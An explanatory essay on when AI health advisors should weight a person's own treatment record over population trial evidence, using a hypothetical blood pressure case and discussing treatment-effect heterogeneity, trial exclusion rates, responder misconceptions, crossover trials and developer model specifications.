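# When AI Advice Should Favor an Individual's Own History over Population Evidence

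## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI system that gives advice can draw on population evidence, meaning findings about groups of people, such as the average result of a randomized trial. It may also have a personal record, meaning observations of one person's outcomes, from a remembered episode to a blinded trial. When the two support different choices, the advisor must decide how much weight to give each. Most research on that decision comes from medicine, where investigators have run controlled experiments on single patients, but the same problem arises when someone asks how to study, train or plan a working week.

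Suppose a 56-year-old woman with mildly raised blood pressure has tried two drugs. Trials have found that drug A lowers systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by an average of 4 mm Hg more than drug B. She took A for a month in late winter and B for a month in spring, and measured her pressure at home a few times a week. Her log shows an average of 138 on A and 132 on B. A's advantage over B is therefore +4 in the trials and −6 in her log. She shows the log to an AI advisor and asks which drug she should take, and the advisor must recommend one.

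The drugs and numbers are hypothetical, but the situation is fairly ordinary. Doctors choose among four classes of drug as a first treatment for high blood pressure, and Sundström, Lind and colleagues (2018), in *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, describe the four as equally effective on average, with different side effects. If the drugs in the woman's case were also equally effective on average, the choice would be easier, because even a weak personal record would be enough to decide it. The example includes a gap of 4 mm Hg so that the average evidence conflicts with her log.

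### Average effects and individual effects

The average effect is the mean difference a treatment or action makes across the people in a study. The individual effect is the mean difference it makes for one person over repeated occasions. The following table gives each person's usual systolic pressure on both drugs without measurement error, which nobody could know for real patients.

| Person | Usual pressure on A | Usual pressure on B | Individual effect (advantage of A) |
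|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 141 | +11 |
| 2 | 134 | 142 | +8 |
| 3 | 129 | 135 | +6 |
| 4 | 137 | 140 | +3 |
| 5 | 135 | 135 | 0 |
| 6 | 138 | 134 | −4 |
| Average | 133.8 | 137.8 | +4 |

A trial on these six people would correctly find that A has an average advantage of 4 mm Hg, and a doctor who had to give everyone the same drug should choose A. Person 5 would gain nothing from that choice, and Person 6 would be worse off by 4 mm Hg. Willke, Zheng and colleagues (2012) wrote in *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects* that the average effect in a trial "may bear little resemblance" to the effect in an individual patient. How far the two usually differ depends on the treatment and has to be estimated from data.

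Between-person variation is how much the true effect differs from person to person. It is usually measured by the standard deviation of the individual effects, written τ (tau), which is roughly their typical distance from the mean. In the last column of the table, τ is 5 mm Hg. When τ is above zero, there is effect heterogeneity. This is different from variation in blood pressure itself. If A beat B by exactly 4 mm Hg in every patient, τ would be zero and the trial average would be the right answer for each of them, even if their blood pressures ranged widely.

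Researchers often look for effect heterogeneity by asking whether the effect changes with some characteristic, such as age or disease severity. Willke and colleagues call variation in the effect heterogeneity if it depends on the characteristic of interest, and random variation if it does not. But a person may also respond in a stable and unusual way for reasons nobody has measured. A personal record might reveal this when no subgroup result would, which is the main reason to take such records seriously.

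But a personal record also contains noise. Within-person variation is how much one person's result changes from one comparison to the next for reasons other than the treatment, and its standard deviation is written σ (sigma). Suppose person 4, whose individual effect is +3, compares a month on A with a month on B five times and gets +14, −8, +1, +12 and −4. The average is the correct +3, but two of the five comparisons favor the wrong drug. In this example σ is about 10, twice as large as τ.

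If the woman's own σ is also 10 and her results are normally distributed around her individual effect, her log could have come from a typical patient or from one who does better on B. A typical patient, with an individual effect of +4, would get a result of −6 or lower in about one comparison out of six. Person 6, for whom B really is better, would get such a result in about four out of ten. The log is therefore some evidence for B, but much weaker evidence than the −6 alone suggests.

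Sundström and colleagues designed their trial to tell the two sorts of variation apart. They planned to give 300 patients with mild hypertension one drug from each of the four classes, one at a time, in random order and double-blind, so that neither patients nor staff knew which drug was in use. Each patient would then take two of the four drugs a second time. This is a replicate crossover trial, in which many people each receive the same options more than once, so that a stable individual effect can be separated from noise. The investigators acknowledged that precision medicine for blood pressure has no potential unless the differences between patients are repeatable and large enough to matter.

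They found substantial differences in response, according to *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment*, the protocol of a newer trial. Choosing each person's best drug gave a modelled gain of 4.4 mm Hg over a fixed choice. In the six-person table, the corresponding gain over giving everyone A is only 0.7 mm Hg, all of it in person 6. The gains differ partly because four drugs allow more ways for someone's best one to differ from the common choice. Near-equal averages also contribute, because when no drug is clearly ahead for the group, a fixed choice will be the wrong one for many people.

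### The outcome nobody observed

The woman took B in spring, so even careful measurement could not show what her blood pressure would have been on A that spring. Her late-winter readings on A are a fair substitute only if nothing else that affects blood pressure changed in between. But the weather changed, and she may also have slept better, eaten less salt, or got used to the cuff. Sundström and colleagues explain that trials repeat treatments because a single comparison cannot show whether a patient did better because of the drug, the season, or ordinary day-to-day variation.

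Comparing a patient's condition before treatment with their condition on a drug leaves the same gap, and placebo groups show roughly how misleading that can be. *Does the rising placebo response impact antihypertensive clinical trial outcomes?* tabulates results from 63 trials that companies ran to get blood pressure drugs approved in the United States. In one five-week trial of isradipine, diastolic pressure (the lower number) fell by an average of 13.8 mm Hg in one of the groups on the drug and 6.1 in the placebo group. A patient on the drug who compared only before and after would credit it with the whole fall in their pressure, although the drug's average contribution was about 7.7 mm Hg.

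Changes in individual patients range far more widely than those group averages. *Impact of Renin–Angiotensin–Aldosterone System (RAAS) Gene Polymorphism in Essential Hypertension*, a review of drug response, describes a study of severe hypertension in which systolic changes ranged from a rise of 28 mm Hg to a fall of 76 on placebo, and from a rise of 12 to a fall of 76 on active treatment. Because the largest fall was the same on placebo and on treatment, a patient whose pressure fell that much could not have told from the change alone whether the pills contained a drug.

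Some of this is the effect of expecting to get better, and some is regression to the mean. People tend to start or change treatment when their readings are unusually high. Such readings are partly due to chance, so the next one will probably be lower whatever they do. *Pharmacogenomics and risk stratification in cardiovascular care* mentions a crossover trial with 124 participants in which average blood pressure fell by about 2% of its starting level at each visit before randomization, and attributes the fall to these two causes. For someone starting at 150, that is 3 mm Hg per visit. The woman's reason for switching therefore matters in the opening case. If she gave up A after a run of bad readings, her readings on B would probably have been lower even if B worked no better than A.

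Randomized trials can estimate the average missing outcome for a group, but not the missing outcome of any single participant. Chance decides who takes A and who takes B, so the B group's average is roughly what the A group's average would have been on B. The choice between +4 and −6 is hard because the trial's sound comparison is about the average participant, and the log, which is about the right person, offers only a poor comparison.

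In an N-of-1 trial, one person alternates between the options several times, ideally in random order and without knowing which one is in use, so that season, mood and expectation don't systematically favor either. The woman's log falls far short of this because it records only one switch, in a known order.

### What a language model brings to the case

A language model gets population evidence from its training text, which includes medical literature, and from documents it searches for while preparing an answer (retrieval). Personal data reaches it through the conversation, through memory (notes the system keeps from earlier conversations) and through connected records such as prescriptions or readings from a watch. The route affects what evidence the advisor has. In conversation, the woman might write only that B suits her better and leave out the evidence for that conclusion, whereas a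 connected record could hold every reading with its date.

Consumer products that read such records have spread quickly. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, with a waitlist and a small group of early users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week were then asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. On July 23, the company opened the feature to adults in the United States, including those with free accounts, and let them connect Apple Health and supported medical records. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) puts the weekly number by that time at more than 300 million. It also reports that over 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the separate space the first version had set aside for them, so ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission.

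The terms of that permission have since changed. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using the records. *Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that connections made since September follow the user's general plugin setting, which by default allows actions OpenAI classes as low-risk. The feature reached Android in late November. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same release extended it to the desktop app and to Dots, OpenAI's proactive assistants, and that it is still open only to adults in the United States. Dots can use connected health data to make suggestions, so users may now receive recommendations they haven't asked for.

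More data does not by itself make a better personal record. OpenAI warned in its July announcement that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, such as by still listing a medication the person has stopped taking. That error would be serious in the opening case, because if the record still listed A in April, an advisor would attribute the woman's readings on B to A. Memory has a different weakness. ChatGPT forms memories from conversations, not directly from synced records, so it may retain her opinion that B worked without the readings needed to check it.

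Personal history can also matter in ways that have little to do with logs. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, reports that an OpenAI executive said ChatGPT had flagged a standard antibiotic because it could reactivate an infection she had had before. Her history changed which population evidence applied, since such a warning rests on what doctors know about other patients with that kind of infection. It did not require an estimate of her individual response based on her own past results. The woman with the log is asking for that estimate, which is harder to supply.

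OpenAI says its health feature supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But the woman's question is about treatment, and an advisor that answers it, even by only suggesting what she might raise with her doctor, is judging how much her log should count.

To reach that position defensibly, the advisor takes five steps. First, it checks coverage, which is how well the people and conditions in the trials represent her. Second, it estimates how much people truly differ in their response to A and B, because if they hardly differ, a surprising record is almost certainly noise. Third, it judges the quality of her record, including how many times she switched drugs, when she switched, and whether she knew which one she was taking. Fourth, it combines her record with the trial average, giving the record more weight the more people differ and the less noisy the record is.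 Fifth, if the answer is still unclear and the choice matters enough to justify the effort, it suggests that she and her doctor run a trial on her alone.

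## Checking whether the population evidence covers the person

The +4 in the opening case is an average over the trial participants. Before applying this average to the woman with the log, an advisor should check whether she resembles the participants in the ways that affect how A compares with B. A good trial report gives most of the information needed for this check, including the entry rules, doses, setting and outcome.

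### Comparing the person with the trials

For this check only, we will assume some details that the opening case left out. A is an ACE inhibitor and B is a calcium channel blocker, two common classes of blood pressure drug. The trials enrolled adults aged 40 to 75 with an untreated systolic pressure of 140 to 180, and excluded anyone who took anti-inflammatory painkillers every day. Participants took the full dose of either drug, and nurses measured their pressure in a clinic after eight weeks. The woman's untreated pressure was 146. She takes naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, every day for an arthritic knee. In her month on A, she took half the trial dose. With these details, the advisor can go through the trials' design item by item.

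1. Who took part? At 56 and 146 she falls inside both ranges, although most participants started with higher pressure than hers.
2. Whom did the investigators exclude? They excluded daily users of drugs like naproxen, so nobody in the trials was in her position.
3. Which dose did they use? The trials compared full doses, so neither their average nor her log covers the other's version of A.
4. What was the setting? Home readings tend to be lower than clinic readings, but that applies to both drugs, so the gap between them should hardly change.
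5. Which outcome did they measure? The trials measured blood pressure. If she cares more about avoiding a cough, which ACE inhibitors often cause, the +4 answers a different question from hers.

For every mismatch, the advisor then asks whether it could plausibly change the effect, and by enough to change the choice.

### Differences that matter and differences that don't

Nobody matches a trial's participants in every respect, so a mismatch alone is not a reason to distrust the result. A trait matters if it changes the difference between the effects of A and B. Stress at work may raise the woman's blood pressure by 5 mm Hg, but if it does so on both drugs, the difference between them stays the same. For B to become the better choice on blood pressure, something would have to shift that difference by more than 4 mm Hg in B's favor.

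Naproxen might reverse A's advantage, because anti-inflammatory painkillers tend to weaken ACE inhibitors like A more than calcium channel blockers. Her low starting pressure is a weaker reason for doubt. Blood pressure drugs usually produce larger falls in people who start higher, so A's advantage may be smaller than 4 at her level, but that alone is unlikely to reverse it.

Some entry rules have no such mechanism behind them. *Equality, Diversity and Inclusion characteristics measured or reported in randomised trials*, a review of trials of care during childbirth, found 15 that excluded women because of a disability. In seven, the exclusion could seem reasonable, for example because the treatment involved playing music or showing images. But two others, of warm compresses and acupressure, excluded women with hearing or visual impairments for no apparent reason. A deaf woman who asks about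 warm compresses is formally outside that evidence, but it is hard to see how her hearing would change what a compress does. An advisor that warned her about the gap would give her an unfounded reason for doubt.

### How many patients trials exclude

Exclusion from trials is common enough that an advisor should expect it. He, Morales and Guthrie (2020), in *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, gathered 50 studies that each counted how many patients in a real group, such as a registry, would have failed a trial's entry criteria. The studies covered 305 trials in 31 conditions. The median trial would have excluded 77.1% of patients with the condition, and only 16 trials would have excluded fewer than a quarter. Medians by condition ranged from 34.9% in atrial fibrillation to 96.0% in asthma.

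For the 22 hypertension trials, the median was 83.0%, but individual trials ranged from 1.6% to 98.8%. An advisor therefore cannot assume that a blood pressure trial left out people like the woman, and has to look up the criteria. Where the studies reported which criteria they had applied, disease severity was the most common, listed for 81.4% of trials, usually because investigators wanted patients with more severe or less well-controlled disease. Other illnesses were listed for 68.4% and age for 49.4%.

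These figures could be too low or too high. Most of the 50 studies applied only some of a trial's criteria, so He and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher. But the comparisons they judged to be at low risk of bias had an average exclusion rate of 59.9%, and the rest averaged 17.2 percentage points higher. The main problem with the weaker comparisons was that they used patients who were less suited to the treatment. Even the lower figure means that a typical trial would exclude most patients.

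He and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement between the trials of the 1990s and those published from 2012 to 2018. Newer reviews cover narrower groups. *How often do Australian government-funded interventional trials exclude adults with intellectual disability* examined trial records from 2022 to 2024 and found that only 35.2% of cancer trials and 55.7% of mental health trials had no criterion likely to exclude these adults. *Non-pharmacological interventions for managing fatigue across the lifespan*, a review of studies in people with chronic muscle and joint conditions, reports that almost half of the studies excluded people with other physical illnesses or unstable health. Many also excluded pregnant and breastfeeding women, although most participants were women and several of the conditions are common at childbearing age. Both reviews count trials instead of patients,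 so their percentages can't extend the trend He and colleagues measured.

None of this work shows how often the excluded patients would have responded differently. A trial that excludes 83% of patients may still give the right answer for most of them. The exclusion rate shows how often an advisor has to judge, without direct evidence, whether a trial's result applies to the person.

### Four ways to be poorly covered

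Exclusion is the easiest gap to find because investigators publish their criteria. Its significance depends on why they excluded people. An exclusion for safety, such as one for a known allergy, is a warning, but one made for convenience may mean very little. He and colleagues cite an estimate that 84.1% of trials in leading medical journals between 1994 and 2006 had poorly justified exclusions, so an advisor shouldn't assume that every criterion has a medical reason.

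Other people are poorly covered because there are too few like them to study. Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, point out that rare diseases leave little or no data for a model to learn from. No list of exclusions will reveal this gap, and an AI can easily hide it by giving a fluent answer based on results from a more common disease with similar symptoms. Using those results may be reasonable, but the AI should tell the person it has done so.

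A third gap appears when trials include each of a person's traits but not the combination. Suppose someone has five traits, each shared by 20% of trial participants and unrelated to the others. Only 0.032% of participants would have all five, so a trial of 1,000 people would probably include nobody with the full combination. The advisor can still combine the findings about each trait, but only by assuming that the traits don't alter one another's influence. For example, two medicines might each be safe with a third but unsafe when a patient takes all three. This gap often affects people with several illnesses, and checking each trait separately will miss it.

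Finally, someone may match the participants on everything the investigators recorded and still get results that contradict the prediction. The personal record is then the only sign of poor coverage, so the advisor has to judge how surprising that record is. The woman's single result of −6 is not very surprising, since about one typical patient in six would get a result that low by chance. If she had averaged −6 over eight comparisons, with the same within-person variation of 10 mm Hg, only about one typical patient in 400 would get an average that low by chance. The advisor would then have good reason to think that she differs from the average participant in some way nobody measured.

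All four gaps make the population average a less certain guide, which is a reason to give the personal record more weight.

### The reference class problem

To check coverage, the advisor must choose a group to compare the person with. Everyone belongs to many groups, and these can have different averages. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem, and the logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century. The table below gives hypothetical results for some of the groups the woman belongs to. In each group, half the patients took each drug, and the fall in pressure among patients on the same drug had a standard deviation of 14 mm Hg.

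| Group | Participants | Average advantage of A | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the trials | 4,900 | +4.0 | 3.2 to 4.8 |
| Women | 1,600 | +3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| People with mildly raised pressure | 900 | +1.5 | −0.3 to 3.3 |
| Women over 50 | 400 | +3.5 | 0.8 to 6.2 |
| Women over 50 with mildly raised pressure | 100 | −1.0 | −6.5 to 4.5 |
| The same, with arthritis | 16 | +6.0 | −7.7 to 19.7 |
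| Daily users of anti-inflammatory painkillers | 0 | unknown | unknown |

Narrower groups resemble her more closely but include fewer people, so the uncertainty range around each result widens quickly. Halving the range takes four times as many participants. The group of 100 favors B and the group of 16 favors A, but both ranges include the overall +4, so neither result is good evidence that women like her differ from everyone else. If an advisor picked the narrowest group, its advice would seem very personal but would mostly reflect noise. It could also unintentionally pick the group whose result the user hoped to hear.

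No formula identifies the right group, but a workable rule is to narrow the group only by traits that could plausibly change the effect. The naproxen she takes for her arthritis is a reason to expect a different response to A, though the arthritis itself is not. No one in the trials took naproxen, so the advisor has to start from the average for a wider group and say which way naproxen would probably move it. When a narrow group does have relevant data, the advisor can use a figure between that group's average and the wider group's, closer to the wider group's if the narrow group is small.

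The woman herself is the narrowest possible group, so choosing between her log and the trials is an extreme case of choosing between a narrow group and a broad one. Her log contains one comparison, with a result of −6. If her within-person variation is 10, the 95% range runs from about −26 to +14. Konigorski and colleagues argue that models trained on millions of people cannot identify which subgroup someone belongs to without evidence about that individual. This holds for people who respond unusually for reasons nobody has measured, but it is too strong for traits such as age, which a user can state.

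### When population evidence would be enough

Konigorski and colleagues also ask when a model that knows only about populations could still recommend the best treatment for one patient. They give three conditions, any of which would be sufficient:

1. The treatment works for everyone all the time.
2. The model has enough information about the context, and the treatment always works for everyone in that context.
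3. The model has enough information about both the context and the patient, and is complex enough to have learned the best treatment for every combination of the two.

They consider it rare for a treatment to work for everyone all the time. Even that would not settle a choice between two drugs, because both could work for everyone while some people did better on one and some on the other. For the woman's question, the condition has to be that the same drug is best for everybody. The six-person table in the opening section doesn't meet this condition, because person 6 does better on B.

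A treatment that always works in a known context is easier to find. Vitamin C for scurvy comes close, because once a doctor diagnoses scurvy, almost nothing else about the patient changes the advice. Blood transfusion comes close to always working when both the context and the patient's blood type are known. Someone with type O blood cannot safely receive type A red cells, and a laboratory can establish the type without knowing how the person has felt in the past. In both cases doctors understand the mechanism, and it matters more than nearly every other difference between patients. There is rarely such a mechanism to guide choices between blood pressure drugs, sleep routines or study methods.

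For those choices, a model would have to learn from data which option is best for every kind of person, and the evidence that Konigorski and colleagues cite is discouraging. In a 2024 study, Chekroud and colleagues trained machine learning models to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. The models did fairly well within the trial that supplied their data, with an AUC above 0.70 (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). In independent trials of the same treatments in similar patients, the AUC fell to about 0.5. The study covered one disease and used models much simpler than current language models. But those models only had to predict an outcome, which is easier than predicting which of two treatments would give the better outcome.

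The conditions are sometimes nearly met, but seldom where people disagree with the average. They are also stricter than an advisor needs, because they guarantee the best treatment for each patient. An advisor with no personal information can still recommend the drug with the better average, but it should not present that recommendation as if it were tailored to the individual.

### What good disclosure says

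When the check finds a gap that matters, the advisor should say so without being asked. A useful disclosure tells the person what the evidence covers, how they differ from the people in it, which way the difference could push the answer, and what would settle the matter. For the woman on naproxen, it might read like this:

> In trials, A lowered blood pressure by about 4 points more than B. But those trials excluded people who take painkillers like naproxen every day, as you do. Naproxen can weaken A more than B, so A's advantage is probably smaller for you and may disappear. Your log also favors B, though it covers only one switch, and you took half the usual dose of A. I suggest asking your doctor whether you still need the naproxen, which can also harm the kidneys when combined with A. Once that is decided, you would learn much more by comparing A and B again at full doses.

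She would learn nothing about her own case from a generic disclaimer that the information may not apply to everyone and that she should consult a professional, because it would be equally true for a man of 60 who met every entry criterion. A caveat discloses a gap in coverage only if it would read differently for a typical trial participant. People who see a stock warning on every answer are also likely to skip the one that matters.

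Advisors most easily leave out which option an effect favors. The woman can't act on "your painkiller could affect this" unless she also hears that it probably favors B, which she can weigh against the trial result. Sometimes the direction is unknown, as with many rare diseases, and the advisor should say so instead of guessing.

Some medical search tools already label how well their evidence fits a question. Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, tested systems that retrieve evidence and write an answer from it on 2,972 questions from physicians and researchers. An answer got a green badge if the evidence directly addressed the question and the answer kept to it, a yellow badge if the evidence was related but indirect, and a red badge otherwise. The better of the two systems that searched published papers got green badges on 44.6% of the questions,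 and a library of studies based on health records and insurance claims got them on 50.1%. At least one of these two sources got a green badge on 70.2% of the questions.

Baldwin and colleagues work for Atropos Health, which owns that library, and a single language model did all the grading. The questions came from people who had asked the company for custom evidence, so they may be harder than the ones doctors usually ask. Still, the yellow badge marks cases where studies exist but don't quite address the question, a gap that a confident answer tends to hide. The answer still needs to explain how the patient differs from the people studied and what the doctor should do about it, because the badge doesn't show either.

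### What developers ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", and a user who falls outside the evidence is often in such a situation. Under the revised Spec, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier update, in August, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

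The October version also has new rules on personal context, including memories and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the Spec as saying that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit of using context against risks such as outdated information, and keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask. These rules suit the coverage check because they would let an advisor bring up the naproxen, which affects the answer, and leave out remembered facts about her that don't. If the naproxen appears only in a memory from last year, the advisor should ask whether she still takes it.

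The Spec also limits what a model may do on the user's behalf. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on overlooked consequences: "GPT can surface these considerations and help the user reflect". The model should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. In the woman's case, the model should explain why the trials may not fit her and leave the choice to her and her doctor.

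Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets much the same standards with a different emphasis. It says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and give frank advice fitted to the person's situation. It also counts unnecessary warnings and caveats as a failure to help, which is an even more direct argument against the generic disclaimer. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

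Both documents support disclosure in general terms, but it is hard to decide when a difference is large enough to mention. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so users cannot tell from the text alone what they will get.

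## Finding out how much people differ in their response

How much the woman's log should count depends partly on τ, the spread of individual effects. People who take the same drug would end up with different results even if it did exactly the same thing for all of them. Many doctors and patients nevertheless believe the spread of effects is wide because the results vary so much.

### Four sources of variation

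A blood pressure reading taken during treatment reflects four things, which statisticians call components of variation:

- Person: some people have higher pressure than others whatever they take.
- Treatment: one drug lowers pressure more than another on average.
- Person by treatment: the gap between two drugs is larger in some people than in others, and stays that way when they try the drugs again.
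- Occasion: the same person on the same drug gets different readings in different months.

The person-by-treatment component is effect heterogeneity, and τ measures its size. Variation between occasions produces σ.

Sundström and colleagues estimated two of these components when they planned PHYSIC, their replicate crossover trial of blood pressure drugs. Using repeated measurements of 21 patients about a month apart, they assumed a standard deviation of 14 mm Hg between people and 12 between occasions. The difference between two occasions includes the noise of both, so its standard deviation is 12 × √2, or about 17. The woman's σ of 10 is lower, which is plausible because she averaged a month of home readings.

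Suppose a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by exactly 8 mm Hg, so that τ is zero. If the measured changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 17 mm Hg, 32% of patients would still have a higher reading on the drug than before it, and 24% would have a reading at least 20 mm Hg lower. A doctor might wrongly conclude that the drug fails in a third of patients and works very well in a quarter.

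What investigators can learn about the four components depends on how often each person takes each treatment.

| Design | What each person receives | What investigators can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-arm trial | One treatment, once | The average effect |
| Crossover trial | Each treatment once | The average effect and differences in people's usual levels |
| Replicate crossover trial | The same treatments at least twice | Both of those, and how much individual effects differ |

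### Why "responder" is a misleading label

Researchers often call patients responders if their improvement reaches some threshold. Suppose the imaginary drug lowers everybody's blood pressure by the same 8 mm Hg, and a trial sets the threshold at a fall of 10. On the drug, 45% of patients would reach it, compared with 28% on a placebo that does nothing. The extra 17% are patients who would have fallen short of the threshold without those 8 points, so the difference doesn't show that the drug works only for them.

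The statistician Stephen Senn has criticized this kind of reasoning since the early 2000s. In *Painful dichotomies* (2016), he calls the claim that only 10% of people will benefit from paracetamol "completely unjustified". Suppose 50% of headaches are gone within two hours on placebo, and 60% on paracetamol. If headache durations follow an exponential distribution, in which longer headaches are steadily rarer, paracetamol could produce that result by shortening every headache by about a quarter. A four-hour headache would end after three hours, but would still count as a failure because it lasted more than two. The extra 10% would be headaches that would otherwise have lasted between 2 hours and about 2 hours 40 minutes. As Senn acknowledges, this depends on the exponential model being right. The drug might instead cure a tenth of headaches and do nothing for the rest, and we can't tell from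 the two percentages which is true.

A treatment can even appear to give people a larger benefit than anyone received. In *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, Liu, Senn and Howard (2025) simulated an Alzheimer's trial with 1,000 patients in which the drug reduced everyone's decline by 0.5 points. They counted a decline of 0.75 points or more as meaningful. The drug cut the share of patients with a decline that large by about 15 percentage points, even though no patient benefited by as much as 0.75 points.

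The label also suggests that response is a permanent trait. If 60% of patients recover on a drug, the same 60% might recover every time, or every patient might have a 60% chance each time. In the first case, a patient who recovered once would know what to take next time, but in the second they would have learned nothing about how they differ from other patients.

Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, used a simulation to show how poorly the label "responder" can reflect a patient's actual benefit. They simulated 30 patients with an average starting score of 25 on the Hamilton scale, which measures depression from 0 to 52. Final scores averaged 12.5 on the antidepressant sertraline and 14.5 on placebo, with a standard deviation of 8 in both groups. Patients whose scores had at least halved counted as responders.

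The simulation could then include how the treated patients would have done on placebo, which no real two-arm trial can observe. In one version, all of them would have done 2 points worse on placebo, so responders and non-responders gained equally from the drug. In another, the patients who did best on sertraline would also have done best on placebo, and they gained the least from the drug.

### What the spread in an ordinary trial can reveal

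A two-arm trial cannot show which patients benefited most, but it may give a clue to whether they differed. A drug that adds the same amount to everyone's improvement moves the whole distribution without stretching it. A drug that helps some people much more than others will usually spread the results out. The relationship is:

variance on the drug = variance on placebo + τ² + 2ρτs

Here s is the standard deviation of improvement on placebo, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between how much people would improve on placebo and how much the drug adds.

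Munkholm and colleagues applied this test to 222 antidepressant trials with 61,144 adults, of whom 38,254 took one of 19 drugs and the rest took placebo. They divided the standard deviation in each drug group by the standard deviation in the placebo group. The pooled ratio was 0.98 for final scores (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.00) and 1.00 for changes from the starting score (0.99 to 1.02). They concluded that it may be most reasonable to assume the average effect applies to the individual patient.

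Equal spreads rule out large differences in effect if ρ is zero. But if a drug helps most the people who would improve least on placebo, it both narrows and widens the distribution, and the two changes can cancel out. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020) worked out how much this matters in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*. They analyzed 169 trials from the same dataset, estimated a ratio of 1.00 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.02), and calculated the largest τ that would fit a ratio of 1.02. For comparison, the average benefit over placebo is about 2 points.

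| Correlation (ρ) | Largest compatible τ, in Hamilton points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| −0.2 | 3.7 |
| −0.4 | 6.5 |
| −1 | 15.5 |

Both teams consider substantial heterogeneity unlikely, because it would take a particular negative correlation to hide it. That is a good argument against a τ of 10 points but a weaker one against a τ of 3. We should expect some negative correlation, because a patient who would recover on placebo has few symptoms left for a drug to relieve. At a ρ of −0.2, every τ from 0 to 3.7 keeps the ratio between about 0.98 and 1.02. We therefore cannot tell from the trials whether a benefit of 2 points is constant or varies by 3 points between patients.

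Unequal spreads are more informative. Boileau, Zaki and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection*, prove that if the true variances under two treatments differ, the effect cannot be the same for everyone, even if nobody measured the traits responsible. But in real trials, selective dropout or a quirk of the measuring scale can also make the spreads differ, so Takeda and Sawabe (2026), in *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, recommend treating the comparison as a screening test.

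The test also needs a great many patients. If the fall in pressure on one drug has a standard deviation of 14 mm Hg, τ is 5 and ρ is zero, the expected ratio is only 1.06. With 100 patients in each group, 95% of trials would give a ratio between 0.87 and 1.29, so a single trial of that size provides almost no information about τ.

### Repeating the comparison

A replicate crossover trial estimates τ directly. If each person tries both drugs only once, investigators have one difference per person. With a τ of 5 and a σ of 10, those differences would have a standard deviation of 11.2 (the square root of 5² + 10²), but investigators could not tell how much of that variation came from stable differences between people. When each person repeats the comparison, their individual effect appears in both differences, while the noise is new each time. The correlation between the first and second differences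 is τ² / (τ² + σ²), which here is 0.2. If people did not differ in their response, the correlation would be about zero.

PHYSIC used a version of this design. The investigators randomized 280 patients in Uppsala, Sweden, with an average age of 64 and an average blood pressure of 154/89 after two weeks on placebo. The four drugs were lisinopril (an ACE inhibitor), candesartan (an angiotensin-receptor blocker), amlodipine (a calcium channel blocker) and hydrochlorothiazide (a diuretic). Each patient was assigned all four drugs and repeated two of them, making six treatment periods of seven to nine weeks. A portable monitor recorded daytime blood pressure at the end of each period.

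The planned analysis compared two statistical models. One allowed patients to differ only in their usual blood pressure, and the other also allowed the differences between the drugs' effects to vary from patient to patient. *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) reported the results from 1,468 completed periods in 270 patients. The differences varied considerably (P < 0.001), but only for some pairs of drugs. They varied when either lisinopril or candesartan was compared with either amlodipine or hydrochlorothiazide. The investigators ruled out large variation between lisinopril and candesartan, and between amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide. They considered the choice within those two pairs unimportant, according to I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians.

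Lisinopril and candesartan act on the same hormone system, so it makes sense that a patient who does well on one does about as well on the other. The value of τ therefore depends on which drugs are compared, and no single figure describes how much people differ in their response to blood pressure drugs.

The modeled gain of 4.4 mm Hg from giving each patient their best drug assumes "the fitted model to be true", according to the investigators quoted in Healio's *Effectiveness of common blood pressure drugs varies widely* (2023). It also compares personal choice with a fixed choice in general. Lisinopril was the most effective drug on average, and the gain over giving it to everyone was 3.1 mm Hg. That is the fairer figure for an advisor who would otherwise recommend the drug with the best average. PACE-CME's *Substantial variation in SBP response to common antihypertensive drugs* (2023) adds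 that the benefit was particularly large when choosing between amlodipine and either lisinopril or candesartan.

Both gains assume that doctors already know each patient's best drug. Sundström told Healio that the trial did not investigate how to find it. Doctors who had to rely on noisy readings would sometimes choose wrongly, so patients would gain less in practice. Some patients also did not take their drugs as planned. The trial tested only one drug at a time, whereas most guidelines recommend starting with two.

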